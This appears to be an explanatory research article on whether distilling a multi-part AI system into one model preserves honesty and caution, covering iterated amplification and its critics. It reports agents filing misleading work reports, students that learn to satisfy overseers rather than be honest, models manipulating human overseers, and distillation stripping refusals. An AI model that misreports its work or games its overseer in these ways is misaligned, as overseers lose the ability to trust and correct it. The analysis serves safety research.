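# Does distilling a decomposed AI system into one model preserve its honesty and caution?

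## What a decomposed system is, and what distilling it changes

A decomposed system is an AI system that splits a task among several separate parts. One call to a language model might write a plan, other calls carry out the steps, and another check the results, while ordinary software passes material between the calls and blocks certain actions. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher. The teacher was originally a single larger model, but here it is the whole decomposed system, so the student has to do the work of all the parts.

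Developers distil decomposed systems to save money and time. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, turned published multi-agent workflows for data analysis into written instructions for one agent. That agent ran 2.4 to 17.7 times faster than the original workflows and beat them on five of six aggregate measures. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, instead trained a small model to work without the specialised software that had surrounded it. This cut the input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) it needed per task by 27% to 87%. Both groups measured how well the new agent did its tasks, but not whether it was as honest or as careful as the system it replaced, which very few experiments have measured.

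### An assistant that pays invoices

An invented example makes the question concrete. A company has an assistant that pays its suppliers, built from four parts.

| Part | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (a model) | The supplier's email and invoice | Lists the steps: find the purchase order, look up the supplier, pay, report |
| Worker (a model with tools) | The plan, the email, the company's records | Looks things up, proposes a payment, writes the report |
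| Checker (a separate model call) | The proposed payment, the purchase order, the supplier's record | Approves or rejects the payment |
| Gate (ordinary code) | The amount, and whether a person has approved it | Holds any payment above $1,000 that no person has approved |

Suppose an email asks for $900, gives a new bank account, and stresses that the request is urgent. The worker has the email in its context and proposes the payment. The checker receives only the old and new account numbers, not the email, and rejects the payment because they don't match. The gate doesn't hold the payment, since $900 is under the limit. It would have held a $1,200 payment even if the checker had approved it.

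Now a developer trains one model on the assistant's past work to replace all four parts. The student reads the email, uses the payment tool and writes the report. It may well have learned to compare account numbers, but it now does so in the same context as the urgent email, and no other part can overrule the result. The student may also have picked up a habit of asking a person about payments above $1,000. If it skips the question one time in five hundred, that payment goes out without anyone's approval.

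The company can keep the gate after distillation. The gate is a few lines of code that compare an amount with 1,000, so it takes almost no compute and works as well around the student as it did around the worker. The company has more reason to remove the checker, because it adds a second model call to every payment, and distillation is meant to save that kind of expense. Xu and colleagues' conversion procedure keeps tools and factual knowledge, and it keeps or drops rules about the order of steps according to a diagnostic score. It always removes "runtime orchestration", which for them includes handoffs, voting and debate between agents.

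### Where a safeguard can live

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a set of reusable artifacts, and a harness. The model is the part with trained weights. Artifacts are things outside the weights that the agent can consult or run again, such as memories, instruction files and tools. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its context, calls its tools, orders the steps and enforces rules on its actions. The survey uses this division to sort methods by where a student keeps what it has learned, but it is equally useful for identifying which part of an agent contains a safeguard.

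When the $1,000 limit is code in the harness, it blocks every larger payment that reaches the gate without approval. When it is a sentence in an instruction file, the model reads it and usually follows it. Once it is trained into the weights, it is a disposition of the model, and there is no line of text or code to inspect.

The checker involves all three parts of the system. Its judgement about account numbers comes from a model's weights, its instructions are an artifact, and the harness requires its approval before any money moves. Luo and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which produces a verdict, from the harness rule that determines what evidence the verifier gets and whether its verdict blocks the next action. A student model could learn to produce the verdicts but lose that rule.

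A *learned safeguard* is a tendency to behave safely that a model's weights produce, and it can fail. A *structural safeguard* is a protection that comes from how the system's parts are arranged, such as a separate checker or a gate that blocks an action. It can also fail if the code has a bug or someone routes payments around the gate, but a persuasive email does not change how the gate compares two numbers.

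Distillation can turn a structural safeguard into a learned one. Ye and colleagues start from a specialised harness in which a rule might block a risky action outright. For training, they convert such a rule into a private warning to a reviewing model, which can rewrite the small model's proposed action before it runs. The small model then trains on the accepted version. They identified 28 habits that the small model, before distillation, showed on certain tasks only with the harness attached. After distillation, it showed them without the harness 82.3% of the time on average. It validated its final answer in 45 of 47 cases, but read back a change to confirm that it had taken effect in only 6 of 12. These are working habits, at best a proxy for caution, but a block that became a habit followed only 82% of the time would be a much weaker protection.

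To measure the learned safeguard, evaluators can remove the gate in a test environment and count the forbidden payments the model attempts. To measure the structural one, they can leave the gate in place and count the attempts it blocks. Counting only the forbidden payments that go through doesn't distinguish between the two safeguards. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) documents this problem in simulated institutions of AI agents, where two arrangements can both end with no violations, one because the model attempts nothing prohibited and the other because the surrounding system stops the attempts. If the invoice assistant's record was clean because the system blocked its attempts, a student could learn to make those attempts without inheriting the gate that stopped them.

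Some harms can't be prevented by a system's structure, so distillation removes no structural safeguard against them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) concludes that rules that fit a type system (a formal description of valid actions) are best enforced by construction, at the point where agents interact, while harms that depend on interpreting a permitted action must be addressed through the model's alignment and monitoring. For example, the gate would allow a $900 payment to a fraudster, and catching it requires some understanding of invoices.

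### Honesty and caution as behaviours to count

Honesty here means stating what the model has grounds for, showing its uncertainty, and reporting truthfully what it did. Truthful reporting is the easiest of these to count, because evaluators can compare the report with the trace (the record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results). For example, if the assistant writes that it matched an invoice to a purchase order, they can check whether the trace contains a call that opened the order.

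Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for twelve models on five file-review tasks. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to look at every file the task covered, even though a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count as looking at it. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This check is needed even when the results are good. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes cases in which the tests had passed but the report still claimed something they did not establish. A student distilled from such a teacher would, if it copied the teacher perfectly, copy its false reports too.

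Caution means refusing harmful requests, checking before acting, preferring reversible actions, and stopping to ask. For the invoice assistant, one could count how often it asks a person before sending money to an unfamiliar account, and how often it asks about a routine bill. The second count matters because an assistant that asked about everything would score perfectly on the first.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 156 short scenarios in which a model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether a deletion is permanent. A crude keyword rule, written after the fact, agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, yet it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs. A student could likewise pass an ordinary test of caution by reacting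 to alarming words. Giving it the same invoice twice, once with the supplier's usual account and once with a new one, would test for this.

Pochampally also found that every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it judged an action someone else had proposed. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. In the invoice system, the checker judges actions and the student carries them out, so the student may be less cautious even if it has the same knowledge as the checker. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the two settings also differed in response format and in whether anyone mentioned permission. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, three of the models chose correctly in at least 97% of cases, so keeping the $1,000 rule in the student's instructions would probably help a good deal.

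Models are worse at adjusting to danger that nobody has spelled out. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), coding agents with vague instructions went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the operation was narrow and in 64.0% when it was broad or irreversible.

### Three ways to train the student

The simplest method is to train the student on the system's answers. Each example pairs an invoice with the assistant's final action, which is to pay it, decline it, or pass it to a person. The developer can do this without access to the system's internal steps. The worker's rejected proposals and the checker's objections affect the student only through their effect on the final action.

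In self-training on traces, a model learns from runs that it produced itself, usually with extra help. The base model works inside the full assistant, with the plan, the tools and the checker's comments available. The developer records these runs and trains the same model to produce the same steps without that help.

Expert iteration repeats a cycle of search, selection and training. The assistant processes each invoice many times, the developer trains on the highest-scoring runs, and the improved model starts the next round. Which behavior survives depends on how runs are scored. Luo and colleagues point out that keeping only clean successes can remove diagnosis and recovery from the training data. A filter for clean runs would discard a run in which the worker proposed a bad payment, had it rejected and corrected itself, even though that run teaches caution.

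### Measuring what survives

A student's score on its own shows very little, because its good behaviour might have come from the system or might already have been in the base model. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend running the teacher, the undistilled student and the distilled student on the same tasks from the same starting states. For safeguards, it is worth adding a fourth arm, the student with the structure put back. In the invoice case, this means putting the original checker and gate around the student.

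Suppose the test is a set of suspicious invoices, and the score is the share on which no money leaves before a person has looked. The system scores 98%, the base model 60%, and the student alone 85%. The *retention ratio* is the part of the system's advantage over the base model that the student has kept:

(student − base) / (system − base) = (85 − 60) / (98 − 60) = 25 / 38 ≈ 0.66

So the student has kept about two thirds of the advantage. But it lets through 15 bad payments in 100, more than seven times as many as the system's 2, so it is better to report the raw scores next to the ratio.

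The fourth arm tests whether putting the checker and gate back recovers the missing 13 points. If the student then scores 98%, the company can have the old protection as long as it keeps running both parts. This needs testing because a trained model does not always work well with the old components. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), a model trained with a draft-and-verify harness did as well or better without it. On a legal benchmark, reattaching the harness interfered with the model's reasoning by giving it similar cases that pointed to the wrong charge.

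*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents under pressure over many turns, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Measurements in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) support that view. One arrangement, which splits a question among several model calls and combines their answers, made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 score 18.8 points higher on the same items. Part of the problem was measurement. The splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, and switching from multiple-choice to open questions alone moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. Unless all four arms get the same questions in the same format, a change in format can be mistaken for a change in honesty.

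The retention ratio is also unreliable when the system and the base model score nearly the same. If the system scores 62% and the base model 60%, a student at 61% has a ratio of 0.5 and a student at 63% has a ratio of 1.5, but a hundred test cases are too few to tell these students apart. The task scores that Ye and colleagues report show this effect in real data.

| Task | Base model alone | Base model with harness | Student alone | Retention ratio |
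|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 1.6 |
| Using several apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 1.5 |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 0.7 |

The ratio is highest where the harness helped least. The spreadsheet test had 100 tasks, each run once, so the harness's 8-point gain is a difference of eight tasks. The ratio would have been 3.3 if the harness had solved four fewer tasks, and 1.1 if it had solved four more. The middle column shows the base model with its harness, but the training data came from runs that a much stronger model had reviewed and corrected, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the student outperformed its teacher.

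Even a well-behaved ratio is an average, so it may not show failures in the rare cases where safeguards matter. For example, if 10 of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, the system might handle 960 of the ordinary ones correctly and catch all 10 frauds, for a total of 970. The student, slightly better at routine work, might handle 968 ordinary invoices correctly but catch only 2 frauds, also for a total of 970. The averages match, but the student approves eight fraudulent invoices for payment.

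Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, uses the term "retention assumption" for the mistake of inferring from a matching main score that the student has kept abilities the score does not measure, such as withholding an answer when it should. This is a position paper that draws its evidence from other people's experiments. One study it cites, of distilled code models, found differences from the teacher's behaviour of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically non-significant correlation between how well students performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers.

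A test of caution therefore has to include the cases that the checker and the gate were there to catch. As Luo and colleagues note about workflows that change form in distillation, if every test case passes verification, agreement with the teacher is little evidence that an unsafe action would still be blocked. The test also needs many such cases, because a student that makes no mistake on 100 fraudulent invoices could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

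## Iterated amplification: the argument that distillation can keep a system aligned

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed distilling repeatedly to build AI systems that are more capable than people and still *aligned*, meaning that they try to do what their users want. Each round builds a decomposed system out of the current model and distils that system into the next model. By contrast, a company that distils its invoice assistant does so once, mostly to save money. Christiano's proposal requires alignment to survive every distillation, so he needed an argument that it can. Alignment in this sense includes honesty, but caution also depends partly on skill, since a well-meaning model can still be careless.

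### How the scheme works

Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, summarised the proposal, starting with a trade-off between safety and capability. A model that closely copies a person's work is unlikely to do anything the person wouldn't, but it won't get much better than the person either. A model that learns from rewards for good results can find strategies no person would think of. But the reward only approximates what people want, and a strong enough learner will find ways to earn it that people don't want. Christiano wanted a method that was as safe as copying but could produce a model much more capable than the person.

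Cotra's example is a personal assistant.

1. A person, H, trains a model A[0] to do the assistant's job as H would do it. A[0] has no abilities that H lacks, but it works faster, and H can run many copies of it.
2. H does the job with the help of those copies. One finds a time for a recurring meeting, another decides what to order for the client's lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H puts the results together. Cotra writes this larger system as Amplify(H, A[0]). It costs more to run than one copy of A[0] and makes better decisions.
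3. A new model, A[1], learns to reproduce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) does. This is the distillation step.
4. H works with copies of A[1], and the resulting system becomes the teacher for A[2], and so on.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned through a similar loop. It used a neural network to guide a slow search for good moves, trained the network to predict the moves the search produced, and searched again with the improved network. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas the only standard for a good answer in Christiano's scheme is how H divides up questions and combines the replies.

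The argument for alignment is by induction. If H's first model is aligned, and neither amplification nor distillation spoils alignment, then every later model is aligned too. Cotra listed both conditions as necessary, along with a capability condition that at least some people can keep improving their work in this way without limit. She also described Amplify and Distill as placeholders for procedures that nobody had yet fully specified. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited objections and gave examples of obstacles that he thought might "totally kill" his approach.

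### What the distillation step needs

A student model can match its teacher on every training example and still behave differently on other inputs. Christiano's argument for the distillation step therefore depends on what happens during training, and it requires three premises.

1. **The overseer is more capable than the student.** A person working with many copies of the old model supervises one new model.
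2. **The overseer can see what the student is doing.** This includes the reasons for an action as well as the action.
3. **The training guards against rare bad behaviour.** It has to cover inputs that the ordinary training examples don't contain.

If the teacher is aligned and all three premises hold, the student should be aligned too. The overseer needs to see the student's reasons as well as its outputs. Suppose the invoice student proposes to pay $900 and writes that it has verified the account. A reviewer who sees only that line can't tell whether the student compared the account numbers or has learned that such lines usually precede a payment. Seeing the trace would help, but if the model doesn't write down all of its reasoning, the reviewer might need tools for inspecting its internal computation.

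The overseer may not stay more capable than the student. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) considered having the amplified system inspect the student every time the training target changes, so that the overseer is always at least as capable as anything the student has learned to imitate. But the student could become more capable than its target by compressing what the target does, and Hubinger notes that the scheme would take too much computation without this compression. Even a more capable overseer could miss a bad motive if hiding one is easier than finding it.

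*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) is an early attempt at the kind of training that rare failures would require. Its task was to produce text in which nobody gets injured. People used a software tool to search for passages that a classifier wrongly let through, and the researchers trained the classifier on such passages. The classifier filtered another model's writing, so the experiment is closer to strengthening the invoice assistant's checker than to making the student careful.

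Ordinary distillation satisfies little of this. When a developer trains a student on last year's invoices, the teacher is more capable than the student, but nobody inspects the student's reasoning or searches for invoices it mishandles. Christiano's argument, even if correct, gives no assurance about that student. Ye and colleagues came closer to what Christiano had in mind when they used a reviewing model to correct a small model's actions before execution, though they measured its effect on working habits and task results.

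### Reliability amplification

Splitting a task among many copies of a model creates more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a system calls ten copies, and a bad answer from any of them spoils the result. If each copy misbehaves independently 1% of the time, the system misbehaves in 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of runs. Distilling that system and building a new one from ten copies of the student compounds the problem.

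Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*, which combines several unreliable agents into a more reliable group. In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals are acceptable. If each agent misbehaves with probability p, the chance that two or more misbehave at once is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%.

This assumes that two good agents always outvote a bad one. If the good agents can't tell a good proposal from a bad one and the group chooses at random, the bad proposal wins a third of the time. Any of the three agents could be the bad one, so the failure rate goes back to roughly 3p × ⅓ = p, the same as for a single agent.

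Even with perfect recognition, the scheme has to start from a low failure rate. The table below shows an invented example. In each round, a system makes ten calls, three such systems vote, and a new model learns from the outcome. The "added" column shows the extra failure rate from distillation.

| Starting failure rate | Added by each distillation | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
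|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |
| 0.1% | none | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.17% |

A model that starts with a 1% failure rate gets worse every round, because the ten calls add more errors than the vote removes. One that starts at 0.1% improves very quickly, as long as distillation is perfect. If each distillation adds a tenth of a percentage point, the improvement disappears and the rate keeps climbing in later rounds. The vote happens before distillation, so it can't catch mistakes the student makes in learning from the voted answers. An evaluator would also need about 3,000 test cases without a failure to be reasonably sure that the student's failure rate was under 0.1%.

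The formula also assumes that the agents fail independently. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of copies of himself and hopes to reduce their bad days from one in a million to one in a billion. He adds that some situations might affect the whole group at once. For example, if three copies of the invoice student read the same persuasive email and it fools one of them, it will probably fool the others, so their unanimous vote would be weak evidence that they are right.

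### The 2018 experiment

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. The model had to follow an item through repeated shuffles of a list, evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs matching a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find which tree in a forest a point belongs to.

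The shuffling task shows how the method works. If σ(x) is the position that item x moves to in one shuffle, then σ²⁰(x) is its position after twenty. The expert doesn't know σ²⁰(x), but it only needs to know how to halve the number of shuffles. It can ask the model where x is after ten shuffles, and then where an item in that position would be after ten more. For an odd number of shuffles, it looks up one extra step.

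At first, the model answers at random, so the expert answers correctly only for two or three shuffles, which it can work out alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the expert and model together can handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 63.

A hand-written program served as the expert. A second model learned to predict the program's questions and how it combined answers, so the researchers needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at most modestly more training steps than ordinary training and about twice the computation per question.

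The student was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on a question than the student was on questions one level simpler, because it needed several subanswers to all be correct. These are the two losses in the reliability calculation, and continued training kept both small for these puzzles.

This experiment tested capability, not alignment. Every question had one correct answer, and the model had nobody to deceive and no harmful action to take. Nobody inspected its reasoning or trained it against rare misbehaviour, so the experiment didn't test two of the three premises for the distillation step. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that a hand-written program can't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they had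 explored these methods only "in a preliminary way".

The data did contain one behaviour close to honesty, which was that the expert program returned a question mark instead of an answer when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the network task, for example, it asked the model for the first step on a path, checked whether a link to that point existed, and returned a question mark if there was none. The student trained on the system's outputs, so it could have learned when to return a question mark too.

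But when the researchers measured accuracy to decide whether the student was ready for harder problems, they left out the question marks, because these were easy to predict and didn't show that the student had mastered the task. Someone repeating the experiment could count how often the student guesses where the system would have returned a question mark, which would directly measure, on a small scale, whether an admission of uncertainty survives distillation.

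The test for a missing link might well be lost in distillation, because it was a step in the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to reach the answers by its own method, and they described the decomposition as something that training discards. The model would perform the test only if it had learned to.

### Yudkowsky: an imitation may contain something extra

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as the person, but objected that nobody will get an exact imitation. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, and much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out a radio signal. Likewise, a student model that passes for its teacher under inspection may still differ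 from it in any way the inspectors can't detect.

Yudkowsky thought the type of inexactness matters a great deal. In his view, a student exactly like its teacher but slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that merely passes for its teacher might not be. He also argued that exact imitation takes more ability than doing the task well. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that plays just like a particular master than one that beats him. A company that distils its assistant to save money will choose a small student, so it gives up exactness from the start.

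Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He argued that a more capable overseer that could see into the student's thinking could recognise when the student chose an action for a hidden effect, and that further training could deal with rare failures. He accepted that if either of these proved impossible, his approach would probably fail. The two men disagreed mainly about whether anyone can build that kind of oversight.

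Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more directly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human, and a highly capable learner would not make such an obvious mistake. This is a decent argument against a takeover, but it is much less relevant to the invoice company, whose teacher is an assembly of model calls and rules rather than a human. A student that skips the approval question one time in five hundred is a very good imitation of that teacher, but it still sends out payments that no person has approved.

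The extras needn't involve a plan or hidden purpose, either. In experiments on subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data with no sign of that trait, a milder version of what Yudkowsky feared.

### Armstrong: safe at what, and with what powers?

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) had no real objection to distillation and regarded its success as an empirical matter. But he objected to the phrase "preserve alignment", because in his view an agent is aligned only relative to certain tasks and powers. For example, a spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. The same filter may do harm if it is given that power.

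Armstrong uses T[n] for the tasks that model A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. He grants that one could probably design a process that keeps an aligned model's successor aligned if the successor keeps to the old tasks, T[n], and the old policies, P[n]. But Christiano's scheme is meant to produce models that do more. A[n+1] will work on the tasks T[n+1] and choose among the policies P[n+1], and a guarantee about the old tasks and policies doesn't cover the new ones.

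Armstrong's condition can fail even for a company that distils once and keeps the same tasks, because distillation can still enlarge the system's powers. In the invoice case, the worker could only propose a payment, but a student without a checker or a gate can make one. The worker's habits may have been safe because another part had the final say, in which case the condition fails at the first distillation.

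Armstrong also described how the process could produce models that manipulate the human overseer, H. If H asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops at the first appealing one, distillation favours models that quickly produce plans H will accept. After a few rounds, the models may become very good at manipulating H. If H screens for corrupted models, the process instead favours those that look uncorrupted. A company that trains only on reports its managers liked would apply the same selection pressure on a smaller scale.

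The main reply, from a commenter on Armstrong's post, is that the scheme is meant to preserve *corrigibility*, a disposition to help users and keep them in control, rather than a list of safe behaviours. A corrigible model that gained new powers would ask before using them, so the disposition could carry over to new tasks. The same commenter warned that corrigibility might be as hard to learn, and as sensitive to errors, as human values are.

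Christiano's own version of the reply defines an aligned model as one that takes no unaligned actions and also judges its more capable successor well. This repairs the induction but makes its first step much more demanding, because the model now has to be a good judge of systems more capable than itself, and a spam filter's perfect behavior is no evidence that it has that ability.

### Hubinger: what the trained model comes to pursue

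Hubinger's objection concerns what a model learns in training. He explained in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the objective a model learns to follow can differ from the *loss function* that scores it during training. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the loss function match what people want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting a model to pursue what the loss function rewards.

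Christiano's scheme does fairly well on outer alignment, at least when the student learns by imitation. Hubinger notes that with unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would converge on a huge tree of people consulting one another. Such a tree might not make good decisions, but it consists entirely of people whom the designers can choose and instruct. This argument doesn't show what goals a real student would learn from finite training. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger worries about a model that performs well on the training distribution but behaves unacceptably on some later input.

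Two student models trained to pay invoices could have identical training scores even if one pays when the evidence supports the payment and the other pays when it predicts that the checker will approve. They act alike as long as the checker is there, so the company can tell which one it has only once the checker is removed, which is the purpose of distillation.

Hubinger compares two ways to close the gap, which he doesn't treat as a refutation. The amplified system could periodically inspect the student for deception, but a student that became deceptive between inspections might already be hiding it by the next one. Alternatively, the student could learn from the overseer's judgement throughout training, to prevent deception from starting. But the student might then learn to satisfy the overseer without having the property the overseer is looking for. Both methods might work better if the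 overseer checked for something simpler than honesty. Hubinger suggests *myopia*, a model's tendency to choose each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the teacher's answer, rather than by the output's later consequences.

Cohen and Hutter reply to the most alarming version of this worry, in which a hidden agent inside an imitator behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. They point out that such a network would also have to contain a part that computes what the teacher would do. During training, the hidden agent's only useful job would be to approve that part's output. They say this job requires no intelligence, so training should tend to replace the agent with something simpler. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 only that such deception could happen, and took their examples from reinforcement learning (training by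 reward) rather than imitation.

Their reply makes a scheming imitator less plausible, but it doesn't apply to the student that pays whenever it expects approval. That student has learned a rule that gave the right answer on every training invoice, and it has no hidden agent to gradually remove.

The reply also applies only to imitation. Hubinger notes that training a model to win the overseer's approval gives it an incentive to fool the overseer. A common safeguard in reward training is to penalise the model for behaving differently from a trusted model that only imitates. Michael Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably restrain an advanced agent. Cohen and Hutter are optimistic about imitation but worried about reward training that relies on this penalty.

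### What each side predicts

Christiano hoped to arrange training so that a much less capable student would make more mistakes without becoming less aligned. A developer could test this by distilling one system into students of several sizes, each under an overseer that sees its full traces. If he is right, the smaller students should mishandle more invoices but file false reports at about the same rate as the larger ones. If false reports rise as fast as errors, the oversight isn't keeping the less capable students aligned. The developer could also repeat the training with the traces hidden from the overseer. If the students are just as honest, the overseer's access to the traces wasn't what kept them honest.

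Yudkowsky's objection implies that students with equal scores on the behaviour their developers measured will differ in behaviour that nobody measured. Evaluators could test this by training several students on the same data with different random seeds, then writing new honesty tests after training. He would also expect that training a student to match its teacher more closely on the measured behaviour would do little for the unmeasured behaviour.

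One way to test Armstrong's claim is to keep the student the same and change its powers. In one condition, it proposes payments and believes that someone else will review them. In the other, it makes the payments directly. Armstrong would not be surprised if the student were careful in the first condition and careless in the second, whereas a corrigible student should ask more questions when its actions take effect immediately.

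Hubinger's concern about training on the overseer's judgement is a reason to test the student with a second, independent check that is not used in training. If the student is learning to satisfy the overseer, its pass rate on the training check will keep rising while its pass rate on the independent check stalls or falls.

Cohen and Hutter's position suggests comparing two students of the same teacher system, one trained to imitate the teacher's actions and the other rewarded for actions the teacher approves of. The imitator should show fewer kinds of misbehaviour that the teacher never showed than the other student, although it may well copy the teacher's own misbehaviour.

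## Training on the system's answers

The simplest way to replace the invoice assistant with one model is to train a student only on the assistant's final answers. Researchers have mostly tested this with a single model as the teacher, and have mostly measured whether the student refuses harmful requests. Their results therefore cover learned safeguards but not structural ones such as the gate.

### Three objectives

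Let x be a prompt from the training set D, with an answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_L. At each position, given the prompt and the answer so far, the teacher assigns each possible next token v a probability T(v), and the student assigns it a probability S(v). Three common objectives differ in where the answer comes from and what they compare.

| Objective | Who writes the answer | Loss at position l |
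|---|---|---|
| Training on sampled answers | Teacher | −log S(yₗ) |
| Matching probabilities (forward KL) | Teacher | Σᵥ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)] |
| On-policy distillation (reverse KL) | Student | Σᵥ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)] |

The developer adds up the losses over the answer, averages over the prompts in D, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the result. The first loss is small when the student assigns high probability to the teacher's next token, yₗ. The other two are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are and equal zero only when they match.

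With enough sampled answers, the same student is best under the first and second objectives, because the two differ only by a quantity that doesn't depend on the student. But the first needs only text, while the others need the teacher's probabilities. The invoice assistant as a whole has no such probabilities, since its decisions come from several model calls and a rule. A developer could use the worker's probabilities, but these don't reflect any of the cases where the checker or the gate overruled the worker.

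*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to prefer on-policy distillation: the teacher can correct text it would rarely write itself. Suppose the student starts an answer by claiming to have verified an account when it hasn't. A careful teacher's answers contain no such opening, so a student trained on them sees no examples of recovering from it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher's probabilities for the next tokens can favour a correction.

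The direction of the KL divergence also matters. In this invented example, the next token determines whether the answer is to hold a payment, ask a person, or pay.

| | Hold | Ask | Pay | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 29% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Student B | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.94 | 0.32 |

Forward KL favours student A, which gives a fair amount of probability to everything the teacher does but pays twenty times as often. Reverse KL favours student B, which almost never pays. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL, arguing that safety training mainly has to keep the student from giving probability to answers that break the policy. However, student B has also lost part of the teacher's caution, because it has nearly stopped asking people.

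### Prompts missing from the training set

All three objectives average over the prompts in D, so a prompt outside D adds nothing to the loss. Suppose a teacher refuses every harmful request. Two students have the same average loss of 0.4000 on ordinary prompts, but one refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and the other 5%. For simplicity, let the loss on a harmful prompt be the negative log of the student's chance of refusing.

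| Student | Chance of refusing | Loss with 10,000 ordinary prompts | Loss if 10 of the 10,000 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 0.4000 | 0.3996 |
| Careless | 5% | 0.4000 | 0.4026 |

If the training set contains only ordinary prompts, the careful and careless students have identical losses, so training does not favor the careful one. With ten harmful prompts in the set, the careless student's loss is 0.003 higher, a gap it could close by matching the teacher's phrasing a little better on ordinary prompts.

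Most student models already refuse some harmful requests before distillation. Training on harmless prompts can weaken these refusals, because the same weights produce the answers to both kinds of prompt and the loss doesn't penalize weaker refusals. On-policy distillation has the student write its own answers, but it doesn't fix this problem because the developer still chooses the prompts.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a student only on a medical model's answers to harmless questions. The student gave unsafe output for 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 46% for the same model before training and 66% for its teacher. Training on agent tasks can also weaken refusals, and there the student may also lose its rules and tools. In the invoice company's archive, attempted frauds are probably rare, and a developer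 who keeps only completed payments would remove every attempt the assistant caught.

### Harmless data and the chat format

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop in refusals in three pairs of models. The teachers were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The students were smaller models from the same families, with two or three billion parameters, that already refused most harmful requests. The students trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions. Half of the training loss came from the dataset's own answers and half from the forward KL divergence between teacher and student.

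The experiment varied the prompt template, the format that surrounds each instruction. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while a plain template uses ordinary text. The researchers trained a version of each student with each template, then tested every version with the chat template, which real users would get. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each student complied with on two benchmarks.

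| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| LLaMA 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
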